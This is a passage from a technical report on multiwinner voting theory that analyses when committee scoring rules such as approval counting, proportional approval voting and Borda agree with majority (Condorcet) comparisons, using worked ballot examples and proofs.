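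How often the readings disagree therefore depends on both the ballots and the extension. In a companion paper, Kamwa and Merlin (2017) study the probability that the Gehrlein and Fishburn committees both exist and coincide, for two seats and four candidates with lexicographic preferences and all rankings equally likely. The three-voter case is small enough to count by hand. Of the 13,824 possible profiles, 11,472 have a Gehrlein committee. Under leximax, another pair beats the Gehrlein committee in 576 of those 11,472 profiles (about 5%), all with the same structure as Kamwa and Merlin's example. By symmetry, the figure is the same under leximin. Under Borda totals, the Gehrlein committee is always a Fishburn committee with three voters. These percentages should not be applied to larger elections, where committees have many more distant rivals.

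When candidates stand for particular seats, each seat can have its own Condorcet winner. Aslan, Dindar and Laine (2022) consider a class of preference extensions that treat candidates neutrally, and identify those under which the seat winners together form the Condorcet winner among committees.

### Why a Fishburn committee is hard to recognise

With 50 candidates and ten seats, a Gehrlein committee has to win 400 contests between candidates, whereas a Fishburn committee has to beat 10,272,278,169 rival committees. A k-Borda committee can be found from just the 50 candidates' individual scores, despite the same number of possible committees, so a large number of rivals doesn't by itself make a problem hard. But checking a Fishburn committee requires ruling out that any rival has a majority over it, and no one knows a general shortcut for that.

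Darmann proves that recognising a Fishburn committee is coNP-complete under Borda totals. To show that a committee is not a Fishburn committee, it is enough to name a rival that beats it and count the voters who prefer the rival. But no known method can always quickly confirm that a committee is one. The result also holds for approval ballots if every voter approves the same fixed number of candidates, two or more.

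Darmann's proof for two approvals starts from the known hard problem of deciding whether k items can be chosen so that every pair in a given list contains at least one of them. Darmann turns the items into candidates and each pair into a group of voters who approve those two candidates. Further voters support the committee under examination, in numbers chosen so that a rival committee can beat it only by winning over every group. A winning rival then exists exactly when the original problem has a solution. Scoring the candidates individually doesn't show whether one exists, because two popular candidates with the same supporters may together reach fewer voters than two less popular ones.

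The difficulty disappears if each voter approves just one candidate. She then cares only whether that candidate is elected, so the committee with more supporters in total wins any pairwise comparison, and cycles are impossible.

When each voter approves two or more candidates, the committee with the most approvals can still lose to another committee. In an example from Darmann with nine voters and three seats, four voters approve {a, b, c}, three approve {a, d, e} and two approve {a, f, g}. Candidate a has nine approvals, b and c have four each, and no other candidate has more than three, so {a, b, c} is the Gehrlein committee. But it loses to {a, d, g} by 5 to 4, because the five voters in the last two groups approve two members of {a, d, g} and only one member of {a, b, c}.

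Under Borda totals, any Fishburn committee is also a Gehrlein committee, so one can quickly find the Gehrlein committee, if there is one, and rule out all others. One still has to check that it beats the committees that differ from it by more than one member, and Darmann shows that deciding whether a Fishburn committee exists is coNP-hard. Baharav and colleagues find the same difficulty when voters decide a set of yes-or-no questions. With an odd number of voters and equally important questions, it is easy to identify the only package of answers that could beat all others, but coNP-hard to determine whether it does.

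## What does a change in one voter's ballot reveal about a point total?

No total score rule can agree with the majority about every pair of committees in every election, because majority preferences sometimes form cycles, which point totals cannot reproduce. Nor can such a rule agree with the majority in every election without a cycle, and changing one ballot shows why.

### A majority of one

For two committees W and V, a ballot's lead for W is the number of points it gives W minus the number it gives V. The difference between the committees' total points, S(W) − S(V), is the sum of these leads over all ballots.

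Suppose 51 voters prefer committee W and 50 prefer committee V. If one of the 51 switches to V, the majority now prefers V, so V must have the higher point total if totals always follow the majority. The switch changes the difference between the totals by the number of points by which that voter's ballot used to favor W, plus the number by which it now favors V. W's original lead must therefore have been smaller than that sum, whatever scores the other 100 ballots gave the two committees.

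This works for electorates of every size only if all the leads are equal. Let t + 1 voters each give W a lead of d2, and let t voters each give V a lead of d1. Then

S(W) − S(V) = (t + 1)d2 − t·d1 = d2 − t(d1 − d2).

If d1 is larger than d2, the difference turns negative once t exceeds d2/(d1 − d2), although W still has a majority. The point total can therefore agree with the majority for every t only if d2 is at least d1. Swapping the group sizes shows that d1 must also be at least d2, so the two are equal. The same reasoning applies to any ballot on W's side and any ballot on V's side, so every voter who prefers one of the two committees must give it the same lead over the other, which I will call the unit for that pair.

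An indifferent voter must give W and V the same number of points. If her ballot gave W even a slight lead, enough ballots like hers would outweigh the ballot of a single voter who prefers V, even though that voter is the majority when everyone else is indifferent. Conversely, if every voter with a preference gives her preferred committee a lead equal to the unit, and indifferent voters give neither a lead, then S(W) − S(V) is the unit times the majority's margin, so the total always agrees with the majority about this pair.

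Leads of 1 and 2 points are already too unequal in an election with five voters, since three leads of 1 add up to less than two leads of 2. k-Borda fails in this way in the earlier election with seven voters. Three voters each give {a, b} a lead of 4 points over {c, d}, and the other four each give {c, d} a lead of 2. This puts {a, b} ahead by 12 − 8 = 4 points, though a majority prefers {c, d}.

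(If a tied vote also had to produce tied totals, an election with one voter on each side would prove the result at once. The longer argument uses only elections with a clear majority.)

If the number of voters is limited, the leads may differ slightly. With at most 2t + 1 voters, the larger lead must be less than 1 + 1/t times the smaller. For 101 voters, the leads must be within 2% of each other, and for a million and one voters, within 0.0002%.

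### Equal effects for equal changes

*Characterizations of voting rules based on majority margins* (Ding, Holliday and Pacuit, 2025) contains a similar condition, called Preferential Equality. If two voters both rank x immediately above y, reversing x and y on one voter's ballot must have the same effect on the outcome as reversing them on the other's.

Instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places, violates this condition. In an example from Ding and colleagues, a Democrat D, a moderate Republican M and a more extreme Republican R compete for one seat:

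| Share of voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 37% | DMR |
| 3% | DRM |
| 32% | RMD |
| 28% | MRD |

M is eliminated first, and R then beats D. If the 3% of voters with the ballot DRM move M above R, nothing changes, because D stays in to the end and their lower rankings are never counted. But if 3% of all voters switch from RMD to MRD, R is eliminated first and M wins.

Borda's rule satisfies Preferential Equality because candidates in neighbouring positions are always one point apart. It can still disagree with the majority about x and y, because voters may rank them further apart. A voter who ranks x first and y last among four candidates gives x a lead of 3 points. For the rule to always agree with the majority, the lead would have to be the same however far apart a voter ranks the two candidates.

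Ding and colleagues mention two possible reasons to want unequal effects. A designer who wants to maximize total welfare may know that voters care more about the gap between their first and second choices than about the gap between their second and third. Or voters may be sure of their first choice but toss a coin to order the next two. Without such information, they argue, fairness and equal respect favor equal effects. In the election with seven voters, k-Borda in effect assumes that each abcd voter cares twice as much about the choice between {a, b} and {c, d} as each of the other four voters does, which may be true, but a ranking is weak evidence for it.

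### Three committees on one ballot

Suppose a voter prefers X to Y and Y to Z. The lead she gives X over Z is the sum of the leads she gives X over Y and Y over Z, because Y's points cancel. If every lead had to be one unit, the lead she gives X over Z would have to be both one unit and two units.

This is not yet a proof, because the unit only has to be the same for all ballots that compare a given pair. It could be 2 for the pair X and Z, and 1 for each of the other two pairs. A contradiction requires another voter who orders the three committees differently.

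With ranked ballots there always is such a voter. Take one seat and the ballots xyz and yxz:

- On the ballot xyz, the lead of x over z equals the lead of x over y plus the lead of y over z. The unit for x and z must therefore be larger than the unit for y and z.
- On the ballot yxz, the lead of y over z equals the lead of y over x plus the lead of x over z. The unit for x and z must therefore be smaller than the unit for y and z.

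The proof also works for several seats if preferences are responsive. We compare three committees that each contain a different one of x, y and z but are otherwise identical. If there is only one more candidate than seats, we instead compare the three committees that leave out x, y and z respectively. So with three or more candidates, no total score rule for ranked ballots agrees with the majority about every pair of committees.

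Cycles play no part in this. Whenever two leads are unequal, the formula above gives an election in which t + 1 voters cast one ballot and t voters cast another, and the total contradicts the majority. More than half of the voters in that election have identical preferences, so the majorities simply follow those preferences. A point total can thus put the wrong committee ahead even when most voters agree about everything. (Such a disagreement does not by itself violate the Condorcet committee principle.)

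### Five approval ballots

With approval ballots, the conflict already appears in an election with four candidates, two seats and five voters who prefer committees with more members they approve:

| Voters | Approved candidates | Approved members of {a, b} | Approved members of {c, d} |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | a, b | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | c | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | d | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | 4 | 3 |

Approval counting puts {a, b} ahead 4 to 3, but three of the five voters prefer {c, d}. Darmann's nine-voter example has the same conflict with ballots of equal length. There, {a, b, c} has 17 approvals and {a, d, g}, the committee that beats it, has 14.

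Other Thiele weights don't solve the problem. With weights w1 and w2, {a, b} gets 2(w1 + w2) points from the five ballots and {c, d} gets 3w1. Proportional approval voting, where w2 is half of w1, produces a tie. A smaller w2 puts {c, d} ahead, as the majority wants, but this can fail in a larger electorate. If t voters approve a and b while t + 1 approve only c, {c, d} scores higher only if t·w2 is less than w1. For example, if w1 is 1 and w2 is 0.1, then with 23 voters {a, b} gets 12.1 points and {c, d} gets 12.

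Only w2 = 0 works for every t. But then a voter who approves a and b gives {a, b} no more points than {a, c}, though she prefers {a, b}. Even if she were the only voter, the point total would not rank {a, b} above {a, c}.

Dropping Thiele's formula and letting the points depend on the ballot in some other way would not help either. Consider the committees {a, b}, {a, c} and {c, d}. A voter who approves only a is indifferent between {a, b} and {a, c} and prefers both to {c, d}, so {a, b} and {a, c} must have the same lead over {c, d}. A voter who approves a and b prefers {a, b} to {a, c} and {a, c} to {c, d}, so {a, b} must have a larger lead over {c, d} than {a, c} does. These requirements contradict each other. Adding the same further members to all three committees extends the argument to any election with at least two seats and at least two losing candidates.

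### Majorities also add up

Majority comparison is itself a sum, in which each ballot contributes +1, −1 or 0 to the contest between two committees.

In *Axiomatic Characterization of Committee Scoring Rules*, Skowron, Faliszewski and Slinko (2018) study what they call decision scoring rules, in which each ballot gives points to pairs of committees according to the positions of their members. The resulting comparisons may form cycles. Committee scoring rules are the special case in which the points for a pair (W, V) equal the points for W minus the points for V.

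Skowron and colleagues prove that decision scoring rules are exactly the methods of comparing committees in pairs that meet three conditions:

- Symmetry: the method treats all voters alike and all candidates alike.
- Consistency: if two groups of voters both put W at least level with V, so does the combined group.
- Continuity: a group that puts V strictly ahead of W will, if copied often enough, outweigh any other group.

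Committee scoring rules meet the same conditions. They also rank all the committees, and they never place a committee below one that it dominates for every voter. Majorities therefore combine groups of voters in the same way as these rules, and both are additive. They differ because majorities give points to pairs of committees, and those points don't have to fit together into a ranking. Points for individual committees do, which forces a voter's lead for her first choice over her third to equal her lead for the first over the second plus her lead for the second over the third.

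### Voters who sort committees into two classes

The conflict disappears if every voter finds some committees acceptable and the rest unacceptable, and is indifferent within each group. If each ballot gives one point to every acceptable committee, a voter who prefers W to V gives W one more point than V, and a voter who is indifferent between them gives both the same number. W's total is therefore higher than V's exactly when more voters prefer W to V than V to W, so majority cycles are impossible too.

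Voters who count approved members sometimes have preferences of this kind. If a voter approves a of the m candidates, the number of approved members on a committee of size k can be anything from the larger of 0 and a + k − m up to the smaller of a and k. This makes

1 + min(a, k, m − a, m − k)

classes of committees. With ten candidates, three seats and four approvals, for example, there are four classes. There are exactly two when the smallest of the four numbers is 1, which can happen in four ways:

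| Case | Committees the voter prefers |
|---|---|
| a = 1 | those that include the one candidate she approves |
| m − a = 1 | those that exclude the one candidate she rejects |
| k = 1 | those whose only member she approves |
| m − k = 1 | those that leave out a candidate she rejects |

In each case her two classes differ by one approved member, so approval counting gives every committee she prefers a lead of 1 and always agrees with the majority. Darmann's computational results are similar. If every voter rejects exactly one candidate, the k candidates with the fewest rejections form a committee that no other committee beats. If every voter rejects two, checking whether a given committee is unbeaten is coNP-complete.

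Even when each voter has only two classes of committees, a rule can contradict the majority if some voters' leads are larger than others'. Suppose there are three candidates and two seats, three voters approve a and b, and two voters approve only c. Each voter has two classes of committees, and a majority prefers {a, b} to {a, c}. Yet proportional approval voting gives {a, b} 4.5 points and {a, c} 5, because each of the first three voters gives {a, b} a lead of half a point, while each of the other two gives {a, c} a lead of 1.

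Approval counting can also agree with every majority when voters have more than two classes of committees. This happens with four candidates and two seats if every voter approves exactly two candidates. A voter who approves a and b then has three classes: {a, b} at the top, {c, d} at the bottom and the other four pairs in between. Only voters who approve exactly {a, b} or exactly {c, d} prefer one of those two committees to the other, and they all give their preferred committee a lead of 2. The same holds for any other two committees with no member in common. If two committees differ in one member, every voter who prefers one of them gives it a lead of 1. The leads between any two committees are therefore equal.

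This is the only exception of its kind when all voters approve the same number of candidates. Suppose the smallest of the four numbers is at least 2 and there are at least five candidates. Let a, b, c and d be four of them, and let three committees contain {a, b}, {a, c} and {c, d}, with the same candidates in any remaining seats. A voter can approve a and b but not c or d, and so rank the three committees in that order. Another voter can always approve either only a from these four, or a, b and c but not d. That voter is indifferent between the first two committees and prefers both to the third, which leads to the same contradiction as before.

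Voters also sort committees into two classes if they care only whether at least one candidate they approve wins a seat, regardless of how many candidates they approve or how many seats there are. The weights 1, 0, 0, ... give a committee one point for each voter with an approved winner, so comparing point totals gives the same result as a majority vote between any two committees. In the election with five ballots, {c, d} satisfies three voters and {a, b} only two, while {a, c} and {b, c} satisfy four. The same is true of the weights 0, 1, 0, 0, ... if voters instead care only whether at least two candidates they approve win seats.

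### The single-seat result

For one seat, Brams and Fishburn prove that if all voters have two-class preferences, approval voting elects exactly the candidates whom no other candidate beats. They credit Inada (1964) with showing that such a candidate always exists. The result holds because each voter approves the candidates in her upper class, so every preference between two candidates adds one point to the preferred candidate's lead.

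Brams and Fishburn also prove that no other rule based on unranked ballots offers this guarantee. Under plurality voting, for example, a voter who likes two candidates equally must choose between them. Suppose one voter likes only a, three like only b, and three like both a and c. In pairwise comparisons, a beats b by 4 to 3 and c by 1 to 0. But if two of the last three voters vote for c, b wins with three votes, while a and c get two each. Those two ballots add nothing to a's total relative to b's, although both voters prefer a to b.

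Approval voting also loses the guarantee when voters sort candidates into three or more classes of preference, because each voter must choose which classes to approve, and her ballot doesn't show her preferences among the candidates she approves or among those she doesn't. Fishburn and Brams nevertheless consider it better than plurality with a runoff at electing Condorcet winners, partly because sincere ballots can always elect one (*Approval voting, Condorcet's principle, and runoff elections*, 1981). A sincere voter never approves a candidate while leaving out someone she likes better.

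That possibility alone is a weak recommendation. In this report's first example, with 21 voters, C was the Condorcet winner. If every voter approves C and everyone she ranks above C, C wins with 21 approvals and B comes second with 10. But if every voter instead approves B and everyone she ranks above B, B wins with 21 approvals to C's 11, and these ballots are just as sincere.

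## Which point totals satisfy the principle with approval ballots?

Approval counting is the only Thiele rule that satisfies the Condorcet committee principle. This result assumes that voters prefer committees with more members they approve, and that a majority means more voters for than against, however many are indifferent. Under a stricter definition of "majority", some other rules also satisfy the principle. Approval counting can still contradict the majority about a pair of committees, as the election with five approval ballots showed. This doesn't violate the principle, which applies only when one committee beats all the others.

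### Why approval counting passes

Voters who prefer committees with more members they approve have responsive preferences, so, as shown earlier, every member x of a Fishburn committee W beats every outsider y. With approval ballots, this means that more voters approve x but not y than approve y but not x. Adding the voters who approve both to each side gives the full approval counts, so x has more approvals than y. Since this holds for every member and outsider, W consists of the k most approved candidates, with no tie for the last seat, and approval counting elects only W.

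The same sum shows that one candidate beats another exactly when she has more approvals. Majorities between candidates therefore cannot form a cycle, and a Gehrlein committee exists unless candidates tie for the last seat. When there is no such tie, any rule that satisfies the Gehrlein version of the principle must choose the same committee as approval counting, whether or not the rule adds up points.

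The Fishburn version applies in fewer elections than the Gehrlein version. In the five-ballot election, a, b and c tie for two seats with two approvals each, so there is neither a Gehrlein committee nor a Fishburn committee, and approval counting violates neither version by ranking {a, b} above {c, d}. In Darmann's nine-voter election, only the Gehrlein version applies, because the Gehrlein committee loses to another committee.

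Laffond and Lainé (2010), in *Does Choosing Committees from Approval Balloting Fulfill the Electorate’s Will?*, start from a different-looking assumption, that voters prefer committees closer to their ballots. The distance is the number of candidates who are on the ballot or on the committee but not on both. If a voter approves s candidates and p of them win seats, the distance is

(s − p) + (k − p) = s + k − 2p.

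Only p varies from one committee to another, so with a fixed number of seats this is the same as preferring more approved winners.

Satisfying the principle doesn't guarantee much when no Fishburn committee exists. Laffond and Lainé note that approval counting can then elect a committee that almost all voters would exchange for another. Suppose twelve voters are filling ten seats. Two of them approve the same ten candidates, and the other ten voters each approve a different candidate from a second group of ten. Approval counting elects the first ten candidates, with two approvals each, though ten of the twelve voters prefer the second ten. Approval counting never elects a committee when every voter prefers another, because the other committee would have more approvals in total.

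### Weights that fall

Proportional approval voting, with weights 1 and 1/2 for two seats, fails in an election with eleven voters. Six approve {a, b} and five approve {c, d}. Only {a, b} gives the six voters two winners they approve, so all six prefer it to every other pair. They outnumber the rest, which makes {a, b} the Fishburn committee. Its points tell against it:

| Committee | Approval counting | Proportional approval voting |
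|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | 12 | 9 |
| {a, c}, {a, d}, {b, c}, {b, d} | 11 | 11 |
| {c, d} | 10 | 7.5 |

If c replaces b, six voters lose a second approved winner, which lowers the total by half a point each, and five voters gain a first approved winner, which raises it by a full point each.

A gentler fall in the weights only delays the failure. With w1 set to 1, {a, b} gets 6 + 6·w2 points and {a, c} gets 11, so w2 must be larger than 5/6. If t + 1 voters approve {a, b} and t approve {c, d}, {a, b} stays ahead of {a, c} only if

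(t + 1)·w2 > t, or w2 > t/(t + 1).

With 101 voters, w2 must exceed 50/51. No weight below 1 meets this condition for every t. Proportional approval voting fails even with three voters (t = 1), because {a, b} ties with each of the four mixed pairs and the principle requires it to win alone.

### Weights that rise

Weights of 1 and 2 favor committees that give voters both of their candidates, and they fail in the opposite way. Suppose four voters approve only a, four approve only b, and three approve {c, d}. The pair {a, b} beats {c, d} by 8 to 3. It also beats each mixed pair by 4 to 3. Against {a, c}, for example, the four b voters prefer {a, b}, the three {c, d} voters prefer {a, c}, and the four a voters are indifferent. So {a, b} is the Fishburn committee, but it gets 8 points, one from each of eight voters, while {c, d} gets 9, three from each of three voters.

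If t + 1 voters approve only a, t + 1 approve only b and t approve {c, d}, then {a, b} gets 2t + 2 points and {c, d} gets t(1 + w2). The majority's committee wins only if

w2 < 1 + 2/t.

Every weight above 1 violates this once t is large enough. Together the two tests leave only w2 = 1, which is approval counting. (If w1 is 0 and w2 is positive, {a, b} gets nothing in the second election and {c, d} wins. If both weights are 0, all committees tie.)

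The exact equality holds only if the number of voters is unlimited. For example, a second weight of 0.99 passes the first test in any election of this kind with fewer than 199 voters.

### More than two seats

Both elections can be enlarged to test any two consecutive weights, w(j+1) and w(j+2), with k seats. Each enlarged election has j extra candidates whom all the original voters also approve, and another k − 2 − j candidates who each have a separate bloc of supporters. Each bloc is larger than the whole original electorate, and its members approve only their own candidate. The committee W consists of a, b and all the added candidates, so it has k members.

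W is the Fishburn committee in both enlarged elections:

- If a rival leaves out a candidate with her own bloc, that bloc prefers W. Other blocs already have the one winner they want, so only original voters can prefer the rival, and there are too few of them.
- Any other rival leaves out a, b or one of the j shared candidates. The original voters who approve a or b have no approved candidates outside W, so they cannot prefer the rival. At least t + 1 of them lose an approved winner and prefer W. Only the t voters who approve c and d can prefer the rival.

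The original voters now approve j winners before we count a, b, c and d, so w(j+1) and w(j+2) replace w1 and w2. The blocs give the same points to both committees in each comparison. The falling test therefore requires w(j+2) to be at least w(j+1), and the rising test requires w(j+2) to be at most w(j+1), so the two weights must be equal. Since this holds for every j from 0 to k − 2, all k weights must be equal.

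The enlarged elections need at least two losing candidates. The general argument below for points that depend on ballot length also covers elections with only one.

### A council with eight seats

Laslier and Rachidi (2017), in *A multi-winner election*, applied several sets of weights to ballots from the 2016 election for the council of the Social Choice and Welfare society. Sixty-three voters elected eight of twelve candidates by approval counting. Laslier and Rachidi assumed that the voters would have cast the same ballots under the other rules.

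Approval counting elected candidates A to H. Proportional approval voting would have replaced H, who had 29 approvals, with I, who had 28. The two committees differ only in H and I, so a voter who approved just one of them preferred the committee containing that candidate. Since H had one more approval than I, exactly one more voter preferred the committee with H than the committee with I.

Since A to H each had more approvals than every other candidate, they form the Gehrlein committee, and proportional approval voting violates the Gehrlein version of the principle on these ballots. It also violates the Fishburn version if this committee beats the 462 committees that differ from it by more than one member. The approval totals aren't enough to determine whether it does, because the result depends on which candidates each voter approved.

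One of the other rules gives a committee one point for every voter who approves at least half of its members, so only the fourth weight is above zero. It produces a tie between two committees, A to G with J and A to G with L. L had 20 approvals, the fewest of any candidate.

### When only an absolute majority counts

If a committee must instead beat every rival by an absolute majority, the result changes for rising weights but not for falling ones.

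In the election with six and five voters, nobody is indifferent between {a, b} and any other pair. The six supporters of {a, b} are an absolute majority, so proportional approval voting still violates the principle. In the example against rising weights, only four of the eleven voters prefer {a, b} to {a, c}. No committee there has an absolute majority over every rival, so the principle no longer requires anything.

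For two seats, every second weight of at least 1 passes this version. Suppose an absolute majority prefers {a, b} to every other pair, and let c be any other candidate. The contest with {b, c} shows that more than half of the voters approve a but not c. The contest with {a, c} shows that more than half approve b but not c. Call these two groups P and Q, and let n be the number of voters. Nobody who approves c belongs to either group, so at most n − (approvals of c) voters belong to at least one of them. The number who belong to both is therefore at least

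|P| + |Q| − n + (approvals of c).

Since |P| + |Q| is larger than n, more voters approve both a and b than approve c at all.

With w1 = 1, a pair's points equal its total approvals plus w2 − 1 for each voter who approves both members. {a, b} has more total approvals than any rival pair, and more voters approve both of its members because every rival includes an outsider such as c. If w2 is at least 1, neither part of the sum favors a rival, so {a, b} wins. Weights of w1 = 0 and w2 = 1 also satisfy the principle, even though a voter who approves only one winner then adds no points.

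With three seats, steeply rising weights can fail again, because each pair of members can have its own supporters while nobody approves all three:

| Voters | Approved candidates | Approved members of {a, b, c} |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | a, b | 2 |
| 2 | b, c | 2 |
| 2 | a, c | 2 |
| 1 | d, e, f | 0 |

If a rival committee replaces one member of {a, b, c}, the four voters who approve that member prefer the original, and they are a majority of the seven. If it replaces two or three members, all six voters who approve two of a, b and c prefer the original. But with weights of 1, 1 and 11 for the first, second and third approved members, {a, b, c} gets 12 points in total and loses to {d, e, f}, which gets 13 from a single ballot. Larger elections of the same kind rule out any third weight above twice the sum of the first two. In these elections, r + 1 voters approve each pair from {a, b, c} and r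 voters approve d, e and f, with r large enough for {d, e, f} to win.

Darmann describes Fishburn's 1981 definition with the phrase "preferred by a majority of voters", which is easy to read in either sense. Darmann's own formal definition compares the number of voters who consider one committee at least as good as the other with the number who consider the other at least as good. An indifferent voter adds one to both counts, so she has no effect. Laffond and Lainé also compare the numbers for and against. Under these definitions, rising weights do not satisfy the principle.

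### Points that depend on the length of the ballot

A Thiele rule gives a voter who approves many candidates more influence over some contests than a voter who approves one. Satisfaction approval voting instead gives every voter a single vote, which she splits equally among the candidates she approves.

Kilgour illustrates this rule in a chapter of Laslier and Sanver's *Handbook on Approval Voting* (2010), with six voters, six candidates and two seats. With letters for the candidates, the ballots are a, a, bcd, bd, bce and cef. The candidates' totals are:

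| | a | b | c | d | e | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Split votes | 2 | 1.17 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

Approval counting elects {b, c}, and satisfaction approval voting elects {a, b}. Checking all fourteen rivals shows that {b, c} is the Fishburn committee. For example, it beats {a, b} by 3 to 2 because three voters approve c but not a, and two approve a but not c. Satisfaction approval voting therefore violates the principle, as does proportional approval voting, under which {a, b}, {a, c} and {b, c} tie with 5 points each.

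Split votes would fail the principle even if it required an absolute majority. If three voters approve {a, b} and two approve only c, three of the five voters prefer {a, b} to each of the other pairs. But {a, b} gets 3 points, while {a, c} gets 3.5.

Kilgour shows that a committee's points under Thiele's formula equal the sum of separate scores for its members only if the weights are equal. Scoring candidates separately doesn't fully explain why approval counting satisfies the principle, because satisfaction approval voting also does this and fails. It fails because the lead a ballot gives an approved candidate over an unapproved one varies from ballot to ballot.

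The argument about equal leads from the previous section rules out every such scheme. If a total score rule treats all candidates alike, the points a ballot gives a committee can depend only on how many of the committee's members it approves and how many candidates it approves in total. Let W and W′ be two committees that are identical except that W contains a and W′ contains c. Suppose t + 1 voters cast identical ballots that include a but not c, and t voters cast identical ballots that include c but not a. For W to win for every t, the second ballot's lead for W′ cannot be larger than the first ballot's lead for W.

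The principle requires W to win only if it also beats all the other committees. Additional voters who are indifferent between W and W′ can ensure this:

- A bloc larger than the original 2t + 1 voters approves exactly a and c. This bloc prefers W to any committee that keeps the other k − 1 members but replaces a with someone other than c.
- For each of the other k − 1 members, a separate bloc approves only that member. If each of these blocs is larger than the original voters and the {a, c} bloc combined, W beats any committee that leaves out one of these members.

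The additional voters give W and W′ equal points, so the original voters still decide between them, and they favor W by t + 1 to t. The argument also works with a and c exchanged. Every approved winner must therefore add the same positive number of points, whether she is the first or fifth winner the voter approved and whether the ballot names two candidates or ten. The rule is then equivalent to approval counting whenever there are fewer seats than candidates.

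This derivation assumes that points are additive, candidates are treated equally, the number of voters is unlimited, and voters may approve as many candidates as they like. Without the last assumption, some differences between rules disappear. For example, if every voter must approve exactly three candidates, satisfaction approval voting elects the same committees as approval counting, because splitting each vote divides all totals by three.

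### What the characterisations add

Some theorists start from general properties of a voting rule and derive the points from them. *Refined Characterizations of Approval-based Committee Scoring Rules* shows that Thiele rules are exactly the rules that treat all voters alike and all candidates alike and also meet three other conditions:

- Reinforcement: if two groups of voters, voting separately, have winning committees in common, exactly those committees win when the groups vote together.
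- Continuity: if enough copies of one group's ballots join another group's ballots, only committees that win in the first group can win overall.
- Independence of losers: a winning committee still wins if some voters withdraw their approval from candidates outside it.

Satisfaction approval voting violates the last of these. In Kilgour's example, it elects {a, b}. If the voter who approves c, e and f drops e and f from her ballot, her whole vote goes to c, who then overtakes b and wins the second seat.

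Together with the failure of unequal weights, this theorem implies a result that can be stated without reference to points. Any rule that meets all these conditions and always elects the Fishburn committee when there is one must be approval counting. The principle alone isn't enough to single out approval counting, because it doesn't restrict the outcome when there is no Fishburn committee.

The same work characterises the rules that multiply each approval by a weight that depends on how many candidates the ballot approves, including satisfaction approval voting. Under its main new condition, choice set convexity, if {a, b, c} and {a, d, e} both win, then every committee made up of a and two of b, c, d and e must also win. This makes sense if only the candidates' individual quality matters, because the tie suggests that b, c, d and e are equally good. When there are at least two losing candidates,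 the only rules in both families are approval counting and the trivial rule under which all committees always tie.

A similar theorem for the whole class of approval-based scoring rules has been harder to prove. Lackner and Skowron characterised these rules as methods of ranking all committees from best to worst. In *Axiomatic characterizations of consistent approval-based committee choice rules* (2021), they turned to rules that name only the winners and so don't show how the losing committees compare. According to *Refined Characterizations of Approval-based Committee Scoring Rules*, the proof of the later theorem is incomplete because it constructs comparisons between committees without showing that these comparisons contain no cycles. The gap matters because majority comparisons, which also add up over voters, can form cycles.

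*Refined Characterizations of Approval-based Committee Scoring Rules* also shows that approval counting is the only Thiele rule that meets the excellence criterion, a condition close to Condorcet's. The criterion applies when the candidates are divided into parties and each voter approves all the members of one party. If every member of a party wins a seat, so must every member of any party with more supporters. The proof, like the tests above, uses margins of one vote.

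But the excellence criterion can require a committee that most voters would replace. Suppose there are two seats, ten voters approve {a, b}, nine approve only c and nine approve only d. The criterion requires {a, b}, which is also the Gehrlein committee, although {c, d} beats it by 18 to 10. The Fishburn version requires nothing here, because only {a, b} could have been a Fishburn committee and it loses to {c, d}.

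## Can any scoring rule for ranked ballots satisfy the principle?

Ranked ballots have no counterpart to approval counting, because with three or more candidates, every total score rule for them violates both the Gehrlein and Fishburn versions of the principle, for any number of seats. Nine ballots are enough to prove this.

### Nine voters and one seat

| Voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 2 | acb |
| 2 | cba |
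| 3 | bac |
| 2 | abc |

Candidate b beats a by 5 to 4 and c by 5 to 4, so b is the Condorcet winner. The next table shows how often each candidate appears in each position.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| b | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| c | 2 | 2 | 5 |

Suppose a first place is worth s1 points, a second place s2 and a third place s3, and a better position is never worth less than a worse one. Then a's total minus b's total is s1 − s2, which cannot be negative. Under Borda's rule, for example, a gets 11 points, b gets 10 and c gets 6. If s1 and s2 are equal, a and b tie, which also violates the principle because b has to win alone.

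Six of the nine ballots, two each of acb, cba and bac, cause the problem. Each candidate is first on two of them, second on two and third on two, so they give all three candidates the same number of points. But their majorities form a cycle in which b beats a, a beats c and c beats b, each by 4 to 2. The other three ballots, two abc and one bac, favor a over b by 2 to 1. Since the six ballots give a and b equal points, a's advantage on the other three decides which of them scores higher. In the majority contest between a and b, the six ballots give b a margin of two votes, which outweighs a's margin of one on the other three.

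The scores cancel because one voter who ranks a first and b last offsets two voters who rank b just above a. On an acb ballot, a scores s1 − s3 more points than b. On a cba ballot, b scores s2 − s3 more than a, and on a bac ballot, b scores s1 − s2 more. The last two leads add up to exactly the first, so a and b tie on points across the three ballots, although b would win a majority vote among the same voters by two to one.

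### Changing one of the nine ballots

If one bac voter changes her ballot to abc, a beats b by 5 to 4 and still beats c by 7 to 2, so a is now the Condorcet winner. The same happens if one cba voter switches to cab instead. Either switch moves one vote from b to a in the contest between them, regardless of where the two candidates stood on the ballot.

For points it does make a difference. The switch at the top of the ballot adds 2(s1 − s2) to a's lead over b, while the switch at the bottom adds 2(s2 − s3):

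| | a's lead over b before | After bac becomes abc | After cba becomes cab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority margin | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Plurality points | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Borda points | 1 | 3 | 3 |

To satisfy the principle, a rule would need the lead to be negative before either switch and positive afterwards. Under plurality, the switch at the bottom has no effect.

Borda's rule treats the two switches alike, but one candidate's lead over another still grows with the distance between them on a ballot. If a voter changes her ballot from abc to acb, a's lead over b grows from one point to two, while the majority margin between them stays the same. This effect disappears only if s1, s2 and s3 are all equal, in which case all candidates always tie.

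### The same ballots with more seats

Suppose there are k seats, and all nine ballots rank the same k − 1 additional candidates, called T, at the top in the same order. Any remaining candidates are at the bottom of every ballot. All nine voters prefer each member of T to a, b and c, and b still beats a and c. The Gehrlein committee therefore consists of T and b.

A committee scoring rule cannot elect this committee as the sole winner. The members of T occupy the first k − 1 positions on every ballot, so the points a ballot gives to T plus one of a, b and c depend only on where it ranks the extra member. The three possible values, for first, second and third place among a, b and c, replace s1, s2 and s3 in the count from the one-seat election. The count is otherwise unchanged, so T plus a has at least as many points as T plus b. Under Chamberlin–Courant with two or more seats, every voter's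 favourite is in T, so all three values are the same and the committees tie.

T plus b is also the Fishburn committee if preferences are responsive:

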